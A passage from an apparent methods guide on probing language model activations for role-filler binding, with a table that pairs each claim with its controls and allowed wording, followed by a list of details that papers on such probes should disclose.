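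| Claim | What in the probe could produce it | Control needed | Wording it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The content is present | a map that memorized which words go together | random partners for words, and pairs withheld from training | "This map can recover the filler of each role from the activations." |
| Pairs add | a role scheme with so many roles that it absorbs other patterns | new inputs made of familiar pairs, simpler role schemes, and an untrained network to show what training added | "Under this role scheme, the activations are close to a sum of one vector per pair." |
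| Binding is systematic | a separate vector for every pair, or placing fillers by elimination | several held-out pairs per input, compared with the 1/n! baseline | "The vectors for these new pairs follow from those for familiar pairs." |
| Roles have this geometry | the choice of coordinates, the penalty, or correlations in the inputs | pair vectors in place of role vectors, random codes for the same inputs, and several seeds | "The pair vectors show this pattern more strongly than the inputs alone would produce." |
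| The model uses it | a newly trained decoder, a flexible map, or an edit size tuned to each example | preset edits in the original model, compared with mismatched edits of the same size | "On these tasks, editing the pair vectors changes the model's answers as predicted." |

Each wording applies only to the model, layer and inputs the researcher tested. The 96% result, for instance, supports a version of the second claim, because the decoder could read sums of pair vectors as if they were real activations. It does not show that 96% of the sentences were recoverable from GPT-OSS's periods.

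Readers can judge these claims only if they know how much freedom the probe had. A paper should disclose:

- which parts the researcher froze, including whether a trained layer sits on top of any frozen vectors
- the length of the role and filler vectors, next to the numbers of roles and fillers
- the form of the map, its number of trainable parameters, and the layers and tokens it reads
- how the researcher chose the role scheme, how many schemes they tried, and whether they used the test data to choose
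- every penalty, what it applies to and how the researcher set its strength
- the number of seeds for the codebook, the starting weights and the control, with the spread of the results
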